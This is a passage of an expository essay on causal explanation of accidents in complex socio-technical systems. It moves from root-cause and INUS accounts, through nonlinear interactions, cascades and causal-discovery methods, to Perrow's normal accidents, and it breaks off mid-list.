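# Nonlinear and distributed causal explanation of failures in complex socio-technical systems

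## Causes, chains and root causes

A causal explanation of a failure is an account of what brought it about. Accident reports, news stories and court judgments mostly describe a chain of events with a root cause near the start, the single earlier factor at which the investigators stopped and which they held responsible for the rest. Since the 1980s, engineers, sociologists and physicians who study safety have argued that such chains explain many failures poorly. They offer nonlinear explanations, which describe how many factors combined, fed back on one another and changed over the years. Some philosophers go further and offer distributed explanations, which attribute the power to act to people, machines and institutions together. Both kinds of explanation are reactions against the ordinary picture of cause and effect and are hard to understand without it.

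Something fails, in the broad sense, when it does not do what the people who rely on it need it to do. A pump or a pension scheme can fail in this sense. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a study of why engineering projects go wrong, uses a common definition of the narrower term "accident": an undesired and unplanned event that results in at least a specified level of loss. The event need not be a surprise. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 was an accident even though engineers had warned about its seals before the launch.

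A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome. *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (Qureshi, 2008) uses civil aviation as an example. To transport passengers, civil aviation needs aircraft, runways and luggage equipment as well as crews, air traffic control, procedures and a surrounding legal and economic order.

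### But-for causes and INUS conditions

Under the but-for test, something is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie put this test at the centre of his later work on causation. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a guide to his 1974 book, breaks it into three conditions: x and y are distinct events, both occurred, and in the circumstances y would not have occurred if x had not. An event x can meet these conditions in a particular case even if it does not lead to y in general.

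The but-for test is easy to apply, but it counts far too many things as causes. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins observes that any injury has an infinite set of but-for causes, since a worker who had stayed at home that day would not have been hurt (Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*). The test also misses causes in some other cases, where either of two causes would have been enough alone.

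*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives a more precise account of what it means to call something a cause. When experts conclude that an electrical short circuit caused a house fire, Mackie proposes, they mean that it was an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that was itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the fire. He calls such a part an INUS condition, after the initials. The short circuit was insufficient because the fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a good sprinkler in the right spot. Neither the short circuit nor the whole set was necessary for the fire, because an overturned oil stove could have set the same house alight.

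In symbols, let A be the short circuit, B the flammable material and C a suitably placed sprinkler. Then A, B and not-C together suffice for the fire, and none of the three is redundant. Other sets would have sufficed too, such as the overturned stove with conditions of its own. Write X for whatever has to accompany A, and Y for all the rival sufficient sets taken together. The fire, P, then obeys the formula

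P if and only if (A and X) or Y,

where neither A nor X is enough alone. Someone who names A as the cause of this particular fire usually claims, besides the formula, that A happened, that X was in place, and that no rival set without A was complete. Fire experts check just these points when they trace the path of the flames and rule out the stove. In the ordinary case the short circuit also passes the but-for test: with no rival set complete, no short circuit means no fire.

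The experts can know this without being able to list everything in X and Y. Mackie regards such "gappy" claims as normal in both science and daily life. For example, economists can have good evidence that restricting credit causes unemployment without knowing all the other conditions required.

However, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler are INUS conditions of the fire in the same sense as the short circuit, so the formula gives no reason to single out the short circuit. Mackie explains the choice among them by the *causal field*, the range of cases within which somebody is looking for a difference. For example, a dose of radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now when he had not before, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, since it is present in every case under comparison. Mackie concedes that it is generally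 arbitrary whether a given feature belongs to the field or counts as a possible cause.

### Dominoes, whys and slices of cheese

Writers on safety usually trace the chain-of-events picture of accidents to *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by Herbert Heinrich, a safety engineer at an American insurance company. A review in OHS Professional (2021) of Carsten Busch's study of Heinrich dates his famous domino image to 1934. It shows five dominoes in a row, labelled social environment and ancestry, fault of the person, unsafe act or physical hazard, accident, and injury. If the first domino falls, the others fall too.

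Heinrich did not quite believe this himself. In a passage Hopkins quotes from the 1941 edition, Heinrich grants that a person with inherited or acquired faults may never act unsafely, that an unsafe act may lead to no accident, and that an accident may injure nobody. Hopkins calls this a massive contradiction and the whole model a thought bubble, which seems a little harsh. Heinrich wanted engineers to concentrate on the unsafe act or mechanical hazard just before the accident. That advice holds up despite the flawed metaphor, because interrupting a sequence at one point prevents the injury, whatever happened earlier. Qureshi, a critic of event chains, agrees that they work well for broken components and human errors in relatively simple systems.

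The "five whys", a routine that spread from Toyota's factories, works backward along the row. An investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why of each answer, for about five rounds. In the stock example from the Toyota engineer Taiichi Ohno, a machine stopped because a fuse blew, and the fuse blew because a bearing ran dry. The bearing ran dry because the oil pump drew too little, because its shaft had worn, because nobody had fitted a strainer to keep out metal scrap. A mechanic who stops at the first answer replaces the fuse and soon has to replace it again. The routine is useful because it leads people past that answer to a repair that lasts.

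The weakness of the five-whys routine follows from Mackie's formula. Each effect in the chain had several INUS conditions, so each "why" has several true answers. With only two answers at each step, five questions produce thirty-two possible chains, and the routine has no rule for choosing among them. Confidence in the whole chain also falls with each step. An investigator who is 80% sure of each answer, given the one before it, should be about 33% sure of all five.

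James Reason, a British psychologist, explained accidents by how a system's defences fail. In *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzée and Le Coze (2020) count ten years and many versions between his first model of organisational accidents and his "Swiss cheese" drawing. Each slice in the drawing is a layer of protection, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a trained operator or a written procedure. Each slice has holes that open, close and move about, and harm gets through only when holes in all the slices line up for a moment. Some holes are *active failures*, the slips and rule violations of people at the controls. Others are *latent conditions*, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, which result from decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years.

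The drawing shows why well-defended systems seldom fail. Suppose that four barriers each fail one time in a hundred, independently. All four then fail together one time in a hundred million. Hopkins, who defends Reason's model, adds that barriers are often not independent, and that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not. If a single cut to the maintenance budget disables all four barriers one time in a thousand, the accident becomes roughly 100,000 times as likely as it would be if the barriers failed independently. The better-known, streamlined version of the drawing leaves out where the holes come from, which Reason's fuller version traces to the workplace and the organisation.

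### Two meanings of "linear"

Nancy Leveson, an engineer whose own accident model competes with Reason's Swiss cheese model, has written that his model merely reinvents the domino model. Hopkins replies that she has confused sufficient causes with necessary ones. A falling domino is sufficient to topple the next, whereas each hole in the cheese is only necessary for the harm, and if one barrier fails the next will normally hold. Reviews also classify the models differently. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes both as chain-of-event models, while *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* puts the Swiss cheese model under "complex linear models". Much of this disagreement arises because "linear" has two meanings.

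In safety writing, "linear" usually means a one-way chain. The chapter *Linear and Latent Failure Models* in the textbook *Behind Human Error* describes events in a fixed order, with the root cause as the trigger at the beginning and the accident at the end. In mathematics, "linear" means that effects are proportional to their causes and add up. A function f is linear if f(ax) = a·f(x) and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). If two leaks each let three litres of water a minute into a boat, together they let in six, and if both leaks double, they let in twelve.

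An explanation can be linear in one of these senses and not in the other. Sidney Dekker, another critic of Reason, argues that accident analysts have inherited from Newton the assumption that a large effect needs an equally large cause. Hopkins replies with the example of a gun. A light pull on the trigger releases a bullet that kills someone, so the chain is one-way but the effect is out of proportion to the cause. An unpaid loan is the opposite case. Interest increases the debt and the larger debt bears more interest, so the effect acts back on its cause (feedback) and the chain is no longer one-way. But the debt is still proportional to the amount borrowed, since a person who borrows twice as much at the same rate owes exactly twice as much at every later date.

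By this standard the Swiss cheese model is half linear. The hazard travels in one direction, from the first slice to the last, and the model has no feedback to show how near misses lead staff to grow used to the holes. But the effects of the holes are not additive. Holes in three slices do no harm while the fourth is sound, and a hole in the fourth then lets the hazard through, so the holes interact. Hopkins is right that the slices are not dominoes. Leveson's criticism has more force against the single direction of travel.

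### Where an inquiry stops

Qureshi, following Leveson, calls the choice of an "initiating event" in a causal chain arbitrary, because an investigator could always add earlier events and conditions. We can call this the stopping problem. An invented accident shows how much depends on where the investigator stops.

On a night shift at a dairy, an operator opens the wrong valve, and hot caustic cleaning fluid burns a colleague's arm. The correct valve is right beside it and has an identical handle, because the designer ordered one type for both. The regulator had approved the layout under a rule that requires such valves to have labels but not different shapes.

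If an inquiry stops at the operator, it reports human error, and the dairy can retrain her by Monday. If it continues to the designer, it reports a confusing layout, and a new handle would also protect whoever works the next shift. If it continues to the regulator, it reports a weak rule, and a better one would reach every dairy in the country, perhaps in three years. The operator's mistake, the identical handles and the weak rule may all pass the but-for test and can all be INUS conditions of the burn, but no fact about that night makes one of them the root cause.

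Which cause people single out depends partly on their purpose. The dairy's manager wants to know why this night differed from other nights, and the difference is the operator's hand on the valve. A manufacturer who compares plants where operators made the same slip will find that people got hurt where the handles matched. Only someone who compares countries will notice the regulator's rule. The choice also depends on evidence, which is weaker for causes further from the accident. A camera may have recorded the hand and the drawings show the handles, but nobody can be sure that this dairy would have obeyed a stricter rule.

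Where an inquiry stops can also depend on what it can change. Hopkins recommends focusing on but-for causes that somebody can control, which is sensible advice for prevention but leaves open who that somebody is. The manager cannot rewrite the rule and the regulator does not run the training, so an inquiry on behalf of either has a reason to stop tracing causes where that party's powers end.

Inquiries also stop for less defensible reasons. Qureshi lists the wish to assign blame, often for legal purposes, and the temptation to stop at a cause that is familiar and that others will accept. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots were an easy choice as the root cause because the last event before the loss was the firing of the missiles, but the accident report found many contributing factors. The accident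 model behind an investigator's technique also shapes its results, and people can underestimate how much, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*.

### The case for root causes and the case against

A defender of root causes can accept all of this. The dairy has to reopen, and its manager cannot wait for a complete explanation of the burn. She does not need one, because Mackie's gappy claims are enough to act on. If the identical handles were a necessary part of the set of conditions that produced the injury, changing them breaks that set, whatever else was in it. A single finding also gives one person a repair to make and a deadline, whereas with a list of thirty contributing factors, everyone may wait for someone else to act.

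Courts need an end point even more than managers do, because a judge must decide between the parties and an injured worker cannot wait indefinitely. But the choice of a cause need not be just a matter of convenience. In *Causation outside law*, Lipton reports the view of the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré that the line the law draws among causes is often a matter of fact rather than policy, and that it rests on the ordinary distinction between causes and "mere conditions". Lipton finds this distinction far easier to apply in particular cases than to state as a principle.

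The best-known criticism of root causes is *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998), a list of eighteen short points by Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago. Cook argues that complex systems always contain many small flaws and keep running because they have redundancies and because people work around the flaws. In his account, a catastrophe requires several small failures to combine, and each is necessary but only the combination is sufficient. He concludes that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong", and that the habit reflects a social need to blame something specific and local.

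The conclusion is stronger than the premise supports. If each small failure was necessary, repairing any one of them would have prevented this accident, which is all the practical defender asked for. The premise only rules out the idea that the chosen factor contributed more than the others. "Necessary" is also slightly too strong, because in Mackie's account a cause only has to be non-redundant in its set, and something else might have taken its place.

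Cook argues more convincingly later on that the mixture of latent flaws changes constantly, so an identical accident was already very unlikely to recur. A remedy at the end of the chain therefore blocks a path that the next accident would probably not have taken. It also usually makes the system more complex and ties its parts more closely together. The dairy might fit an interlock that blocks one valve while the other is open, and then find that the cleaners need a way to override it. Cook gives no figures for any of this, and the strength of the argument surely varies with how fast a system changes. A cracked bearing from a bad batch, fitted in ten thousand identical machines, will fail in much the same way each time, so searching for one root cause is very useful there. Cook is much more likely to be right about a hospital ward, where the staff, drugs and equipment change from month to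 month.

He also considers hindsight bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents, because people who know the outcome think the warning signs were plainer than they were. Hopkins accepts this when the aim is to allocate blame, but holds that hindsight is a virtue for prevention because it reveals what the participants could not see. That answers only half of the worry, because if flaws are always present, anyone who searches after an accident will find some, whether or not they mattered. The dairy's operators had opened those valves on hundreds of nights, with the same handles and under the same rule, and nobody was burned. To explain the accident, an investigator has to find out what else was true that night and how it combined with the handles.

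## Nonlinear causation

When causes add up, like the two leaks in the boat, each has a clear share of the harm. If the harm is x + y, the first cause's share is x, whatever the value of y. Two causes are additive if changing one has the same effect at every level of the other, and they interact if it does not.

Suppose a worker breathes solvent fumes, and the harm equals her dose, which is the hours she spends in the room times the concentration in the air. With x = 3 hours and y = 4 units an hour, the harm is x·y = 12 units. Keeping her out of the room would prevent all 12 units, and so would cleaning the air, so the two "contributions" add up to 24 units, or 200% of the harm. They exceed the total because the effect of an hour depends on the concentration. An extra hour adds 4 units in this air and none in clean air.

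Changing the scale does not solve the problem of assigning shares. Since log(xy) = log x + log y, the factors are additive in logarithms, and the hours get 44% and the concentration 56%. But these are shares of the logarithm of the dose, and the worker's liver has to process the dose itself. Zero also has no logarithm, so the comparison cannot include clean air. Some other interactions cannot be made additive on any scale. If a drug helps young patients and harms old ones, no stretching of the health scale will make its effect the same for both.

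### Lewontin on variance and causes

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to assign quantities to the causes of an individual event. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one of them only makes the mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall would tell us nothing sensible about who contributed more. Lewontin was attacking the use of heritability figures to argue that better schooling could do little about differences in IQ.

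Statisticians usually avoid the problem by dividing up something else. Instead of asking how much of one plant's height came from its genes, they ask how much of the *variation* in height among many plants goes with differences in genes. This is the analysis of variance. For each individual it uses the equation

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e,

where Y is the individual's height and μ the average of the whole population. G is the average height of everyone with the same genes, and E is the average of everyone in the same environment. GE is whatever the simple sum of those two deviations leaves out (the interaction), and e is random error.

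Lewontin showed that the equation gives only a local result and does not separate the causes, because G and E are averages over whatever mix of genes and environments happens to exist. To check this with the solvent fumes, suppose that two sites obey the same law, dose = hours × concentration, and have the same averages of 3 hours and 4 units of concentration. They differ only in how widely each factor varies, and every combination of hours and concentration is equally common.

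| | Hours | Concentration | Variance of dose | Share of hours | Share of concentration | Share of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 1 or 5 | 3 or 5 | 77 | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Site B | 2 or 4 | 2 or 6 | 56 | 29% | 64% | 7% |

A statistician at site A would blame the rota, and one at site B would blame the ventilation. Both would find a small interaction term, even though the law consists entirely of an interaction. Lewontin warned that researchers reason in a circle when they find a small interaction in one population and conclude that the causes are additive.

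Removing one source of variation can increase the total. Suppose the manager at site B gives everyone 4 hours. The doses are then 8 or 24 units, and their variance rises from 56 to 64.

Lewontin wanted to use the *norm of reaction* instead, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. Such tables are hard to obtain, but for fruit flies he could draw on old experiments that measured how many larvae of different strains survived at three temperatures. The strains' survival curves crossed, so the strain that survived better at one temperature often survived worse at another. The shares of variation that an analysis of variance assigns to genes and environment carry over to new conditions only if their effects are additive.

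Lewontin thought that the analysis of variance had almost no use in human genetics, which goes further than his argument requires. The 83% at site A is a correct but narrow answer to why these workers' doses differ from one another this year, and a manager with a small budget might reasonably want to know it. But it is a mistake to read the figure as a forecast of what a new rota would achieve. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, thought that researchers still under-appreciated this point thirty years after Lewontin.

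### Dividing a joint effect by rule

The Shapley value is a well-known way to divide 12 units between the hours and the concentration so that the shares total 100% rather than 200%. The mathematician and game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to split the gains of cooperation among several players. A factor's Shapley value is the amount it adds when the factors are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

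When hours and concentration both start at zero, whichever is raised first adds nothing, and raising the other then adds 12. Each factor therefore adds an average of 6 across the two orders.

But perhaps the worker normally spends one hour a day in the room at a concentration of 1, and the question is why this day was worse. The dose rose from 1 to 12, so there are 11 units to divide between the hours and the concentration. If the hours rise first, from 1 to 3, they add 2 units, and the concentration then adds 9. If the concentration rises first, it adds 3 and the hours then add 8. The hours contribute an average of 5 units across the two orders, and the concentration contributes an average of 6.

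So the split depends on the baseline, and no fact about solvents settles whether that should be a clean room or a normal day. Lewontin's "impossible" is slightly too strong, because we can assign quantities to interacting causes once we choose a baseline. The Shapley value does this fairly, in that the shares always add up to the total and a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing. An employer and a ventilation contractor could sensibly use it to split a compensation bill, but they would have to agree on the baseline first, and whichever of them would pay less under the normal-day baseline would presumably argue for it.

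### Thresholds

When causes multiply, their interaction is mild, because small changes still have small effects. At a threshold, a small change makes a large or lasting difference, and whether a given change crosses the threshold can depend on all the other conditions in the system.

The biologist Andreas Wagner (1999), in *Causality in Complex Systems*, gives an example with two variables, x₁ and x₂, that drive each other in a cycle, like the position and speed of a pendulum. The outcome depends on their joint size, r = √(x₁² + x₂²). The motion dies away if r starts below 1, but settles into a permanent oscillation with an amplitude of 2 if r starts above 1. Suppose that x₂ is 0.8 and something pushes x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7. Then r rises from 0.94 to 1.06, and a motion that would have died away becomes permanent. If x₂ is 0.3, the same push raises r from 0.58 to 0.76, and the motion still dies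 away.

The starting points that lead to the same final behaviour form a *basin of attraction*. A system deep inside a basin returns to that behaviour after most disturbances, so it can absorb the same mistake repeatedly. When the system is near the edge, the same mistake can push it into another basin, which leads to a different final behaviour.

### Feedback

Like the unpaid loan, a bank run is a simple case of feedback, in which withdrawals frighten depositors into withdrawing more. Withdrawals and fear can each cause the other without circularity because, as Wagner notes, there is always some delay between cause and effect. Monday's withdrawals cause Tuesday's fear, which causes Wednesday's withdrawals.

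The strength of the loop matters much more than the size of the first shock. Suppose that each failure in a network sets off g further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

failures in all, provided that g is below 1. That makes 2 failures if g is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. As with the loan, the total stays proportional to the initial amount. But raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 adds about 91. An investigator who looks only for what started the trouble will miss this, because the initial failure was the same in every case.

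Feedback can also counteract a change. A thermostat switches the heating off as the room warms up, and safety engineers rely on many similar loops. When such a loop works well, the temperature hardly changes, so people studying the system may see no connection between the heating and the temperature.

### Path dependence

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on the order of events and not only on which events happened. Suppose a hospital ward opens with two nurses, one who double-checks every dose and one who does not. Each new nurse copies the habit of a randomly chosen colleague and keeps it, and nobody leaves.

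This is a standard puzzle in probability, usually told with coloured balls in an urn. The share of nurses who double-check will eventually settle somewhere between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely. The first recruit's choice moves the expected final share by 33 percentage points, and the hundredth recruit's by about one. Ten years later, a visitor who finds that hardly anyone double-checks will look for a reason in the training or the management. The main reason may be whom two or three people happened to sit next to in the first month, which probably nobody recorded.

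### Sensitivity to initial conditions

In some systems, tiny initial differences keep growing. One example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole-number part. Starting from 0.2, the sequence goes 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then repeats, so it is back at 0.2 after eight steps. Starting from 0.201, it is at 0.456 after eight steps, because the gap doubles at each step. At that rate, an initial error of one part in a million makes the forecast useless after about twenty steps, and measuring the starting number a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

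An outcome produced by this kind of chaos still has causes, though chaos is sometimes taken to show otherwise. Every step follows strictly from the one before, and far too many things pass the but-for test, since a change in the sixth decimal place would have altered everything that came later. But we can't say in advance which way a given change will push the outcome. Wagner adds that ordinary causal talk is also hard to apply to systems that aren't chaotic, such as his two-variable oscillator.

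### A cascade in ten lines

Several of these mechanisms combine in a small power grid where ten lines share the load equally and each fails if it carries more than 95 units.

Suppose each of the grid's ten lines carries 85 units. If a tree brings down one line, the other nine carry 850/9 = 94.4 units each, and they hold. If each line starts with 86 units instead, the same loss leaves the other nine with 95.6 each, which is more than they can carry. When another line fails, the load on the remaining eight rises to 107.5 each, and soon they all fail.

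So an increase in load of about 1% turns the loss of one line into the loss of ten. The threshold is 85.5 units per line, but the grid keeps working normally when the load crosses it. At 86 units, every line is still comfortably within its limit, and the control room has no failure to report.

By the but-for test, the tree and the extra 10 units of demand both caused the collapse. The extra demand alone would have brought down no lines and the tree alone only one, so the other nine were lost because the two occurred together. Disconnecting 6 units of demand, less than 1% of the total, straight after the first loss would have saved those nine lines (854/9 = 94.9 units per line). The operator's not doing this therefore also passes the test, and the arithmetic does not solve the stopping problem.

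### Why blackouts have heavy tails

Real grids have many thousands of parts, and researchers have looked for traces of cascades in the statistics of blackouts. In *Evidence for self-organized criticality in a time series of electric power system blackouts* (2004), Benjamin Carreras, David Newman, Ian Dobson and A. B. Poole studied fifteen years of North American blackouts and found that the sizes had a heavy tail. Roughly, the chance of a blackout larger than s falls off as a power of s,

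P(size > s) ≈ C·s^(−α).

Under an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, a blackout twenty times the average size is about 22,000 times as rare as one ten times the average. Under a power law with α = 1.5, it is less than three times as rare, so events like the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada are unusual but not freakish.

Carreras and his colleagues suggested *self-organised criticality* as the explanation. The standard example is a sandpile. Grains dropped one by one steepen the slope until it is just stable, and from then on the next grain may move nothing, a few grains, or a whole side of the pile. The pile reaches this state without anyone adjusting it. In a power grid, growing demand corresponds to the falling sand. After a blackout, engineers strengthen whatever failed, which restores some spare capacity, and demand then grows to use it up. In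 the ten-line grid, the load would stay around 85.5. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) simulates a grid of this kind and finds that large blackouts are usually followed by a period of small ones, because the large ones lead to extensive repairs.

However, the evidence for this account was mostly a resemblance. According to Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, earlier work found similar correlations over time in a blackout model and a model known to be self-organised. Nesti and colleagues propose a more mundane explanation. They argue that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do, with most cities small and a few huge. When a cascade splits a grid into islands, the number of people who lose power depends mainly on the largest city in the island that fails.

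Cascades do not always produce a power law either. The ten-line grid has only two sizes of blackout, one line and ten. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) finds that blackouts in a well-known cascade model also tend to be either small or very large. When the network is small and so sparsely connected that it is close to splitting into disconnected parts, intermediate sizes also occur, and the distribution is approximately a power law with a cutoff.

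A heavy tail is therefore weak evidence about causes, because several different mechanisms produce the same curve, and the curve doesn't show how any particular blackout happened. It is better evidence about risk. It means that a few large events account for much of the damage, so ten years without a large blackout are little evidence that the risk is low. If α is 1 or less, the average blackout size is infinite, and past averages can't be used to predict future ones. Nesti and colleagues report that naive fits to all the data give such values, while modern methods that focus on the tail indicate a finite average.

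The two explanations also have different implications for prevention. If the grid organises itself towards the critical point, stronger lines will bring only temporary relief, because demand will catch up. If city sizes are responsible, there is no such rebound, and the best investment may be whatever keeps the largest cities supplied. The size distribution alone cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations, so deciding between them requires looking at what happens after an upgrade.

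### Looking for causes in time series

Researchers can't cause a continent-wide blackout as an experiment, so it would be useful to infer causes from a system's records alone. The usual tool is a test named after the economist Clive Granger. X "Granger-causes" Y if past values of X and Y together forecast Y better than past values of Y alone.

The test works well when the influences are separate, so that the information in X is not available elsewhere. Coupled systems violate this condition. If sea temperature affects a fish stock, the record of the fish already contains traces of past temperatures. Adding the thermometer readings may then barely improve the forecast, in which case the test misses a real cause. The test can also get the direction of causation wrong. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) explains that if the past of the fish stock reveals the temperature, the test may indicate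 that the fish affect the temperature. *Non-parametric Causal Discovery for EU Allowances Returns Through the Information Imbalance* (2025) shows a related error in artificial data. When one variable drives two others nonlinearly, the linear version of the test indicates a causal link between those two.

In 2012 the ecologist George Sugihara and colleagues turned this weakness into a method, *convergent cross mapping*. It relies on a theorem by Floris Takens, which states that in a deterministic system the history of one variable is normally enough to reconstruct the state of the whole. To test whether temperature affects the fish, a researcher tries to recover the *temperature* from the history of the *fish*:

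1. Describe each moment by the last few values of the fish stock.
2. For a given moment, find the past moments at which the stock had behaved most similarly.
3. Average the temperatures at those moments and compare the result with the true temperature.
4. Repeat with longer and longer records.

If the estimates become more accurate as the record grows, and their accuracy levels off at a high value, the fish data contain information about the temperature, which suggests that temperature affects fish. The reverse test should fail, because fish do not affect the sea's temperature. Researchers have since used the method outside ecology. *System Level Analysis and Management of Orbital Debris Using Empirical Dynamic Modeling* (2026), for example, applies it to space debris.

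The method has serious limits. Mønster, Fusaroli and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring causality from noisy time series data*, tested it on pairs of simple equations with known connections, varying the noise and coupling strength. It misjudged the strength, and sometimes the direction, when the two series moved in step or the coupling was intermediate. If the driver dominates completely, each series can be used to estimate the other, and the asymmetry that indicates direction disappears. The method also assumes that the system's rules stay the same. *Bivariate partial mapping for detecting causality in complex non-autonomous system* (2026) points out that the estimates may never converge if the rules change over time, and proposes a variant for this case. For hospitals and airlines this is the more worrying limit, because their rules change constantly, often in response to the last failure.

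### Unique, redundant and synergistic causes

A newer method tackles the division of joint effects as well. Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, measure causation by how much the past tells us about the future. They start from the uncertainty about a future value, in bits, and for two observed variables they split it as

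H = R₁₂ + U₁ + U₂ + S₁₂ + leak.

U₁ and U₂ are *unique* contributions, information that only one of the variables provides. R₁₂ is *redundant* information, which either variable provides on its own, as with two gauges on the same boiler. S₁₂ is *synergistic* information, which comes only from observing both variables together. The leak is the part that the observed variables don't explain. The method is called SURD, after the three kinds of contribution.

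A staircase light with a switch at each end is an example of pure synergy. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. If both switches are equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one tells you nothing about the light, but knowing both tells you whether it is on. The whole bit of information therefore goes into S₁₂. This seems to me to represent the interaction more faithfully than the Shapley value, which would give each switch half. *Season by season causal analysis of the continuum and velocity-resolved Hβ emission* (2026), which uses the method on light from a galaxy, likewise warns that a group's term belongs to the group and should not be credited in full to every member. With four variables, the decomposition already has 26 terms.

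Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues tested SURD on seventeen cases, mostly artificial ones with known equations. It identified the right connections in all seventeen, compared with six for convergent cross mapping and five for a version of Granger's test. Because SURD's inventors ran these tests, the score probably overstates its accuracy. A wind-tunnel experiment with two sensors, one near a wall and one further out, is more informative. SURD detected an influence of the outer flow on the inner flow but not the reverse, in line with earlier research. However, the leak was 99%, meaning that the two sensors captured almost none of what determined the flow. SURD does at least measure this leak, which the other methods do not.

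*Cause-and-effect approach to turbulence forecasting* (2025) lists further limits. The method needs a lot of data, its results can depend on how one estimates the probabilities, and a hidden common cause can make those results misleading. Most importantly, the method relies on observation, and its results may differ from the effects of an actual intervention. Later work such as *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025) breaks the contributions down further by the system's state.

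Lewontin's objection applies here too. If people leave the upstairs switch down 99% of the time, the downstairs switch predicts the light almost perfectly, and about 92% of the information counts as its unique contribution, even though the wiring hasn't changed.

### Do nonlinear systems still have causes?

Wagner argued that scientists are interested in regular causes, events that always have the same effect, other things being equal. This makes sense in a linear system, where a given change in one variable has the same immediate effect whatever the values of the others. In a nonlinear system the effect depends on the other variables, so "other things being equal" means fixing all of them, which describes one complete state of the system rather than a regularity. Wagner concluded from examples like his oscillator that regular causes lose their meaning wherever a system behaves in a qualitatively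 nonlinear way, though he allowed exceptions for regions where it behaves much like a linear one.

His own example is evidence against his claim, because it does contain regularities, though they concern combinations of variables. With x₂ at 0.8, any value of x₁ above 0.6 leads to permanent motion, which is a regularity about a range of states. The rule "if r is above 1, the motion never dies" holds for every state.

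On philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, X is a cause of Y if changing X by an intervention would change Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention must take complete control of X, affect Y only through X, have no cause of its own that affects Y by another route, and leave the other causes of Y unchanged. Pushing a barometer's needle down with a finger meets these conditions and doesn't bring a storm, so the needle is not a cause of storms, however well it predicts them.

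Woodward's account has no difficulty with interactions, because it defines an effect relative to a background B. The effect of changing X from x to x′ is

Y(x′, B) − Y(x, B),

and in the nonlinear case this difference varies with B. An extra hour in the room adds 4 units to the dose at one concentration and 1 unit at another. Losing a line costs the grid one line at a load of 85 and ten lines at 86. These are all true causal claims, and an operator can act on any of them.

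The account also clears up a case that Wagner presents as a puzzle. In a study in Georgia and Texas, newly released prisoners received unemployment benefits for six months and could not work while they received them. The police rearrested them about as often as they did other former prisoners. Some concluded that the payments had no effect. Others concluded that the money reduced crime but idleness increased it by about as much. An interventionist would say that the payments may have had a *direct* effect but no *total* effect, and that we could find the direct effect by paying people while allowing them to work. There is a fact about what that different policy would do, even if no one runs the trial.

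Some philosophers object that Woodward's definition is circular, since it explains causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. Woodward accepts this but replies that we can use knowledge of some causal relations to discover others, as experimenters do. Nancy Cartwright objects that the account treats one mark of causation as more important than all the others. For complex systems, I think the more pressing problem is that clean interventions can be hard to find. Nobody can lower the load on one line of the grid without changing the load on the other nine, because the electricity has to flow through other lines. The usual remedy is to choose different variables. Total demand and the number of working lines can each change without the other, so questions about the effect of changing either one have definite answers.

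Wagner is right, though, that causal knowledge generalizes poorly from one case to another. He cites a study that linked schizophrenia to a stretch of chromosome 5, a result that researchers could not reproduce in another family. Both findings may have been correct if the effect depended on other genes that the two families did not share. Interventionism can explain such a result but could not have predicted it.

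How much of the background we need to know depends on how densely the parts are connected. Wagner compares two networks of simple switches. In the first, the switches form a ring and each responds only to its two neighbours, so predicting what flipping one switch will do to the next requires checking just one other switch. In the second, every switch responds to every other, so the same prediction may require knowing the state of the entire network.

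## Accidents from normal parts and normal work

Every line in the ten-line grid was sound and within its limit until a tree fell, and the loss of one line then brought down the other nine. Several sociologists and safety researchers have argued that real disasters can happen in much the same way. Charles Perrow traced the danger to how the parts of some technologies are connected, which allows small faults to combine into a large failure. Jens Rasmussen, Diane Vaughan and Sidney Dekker traced it to ordinary work, which can move closer to disaster over the years without anyone doing anything that seems unusual.

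### Perrow's argument

Perrow, an American sociologist, wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and later developed his argument in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). An encyclopedia article by Perrow, *Accidents, Normal*, gives a short version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing is perfect. The design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment of a system can all fail.
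2. Engineers therefore add backups, buffers and alarms, which take care of most single failures.
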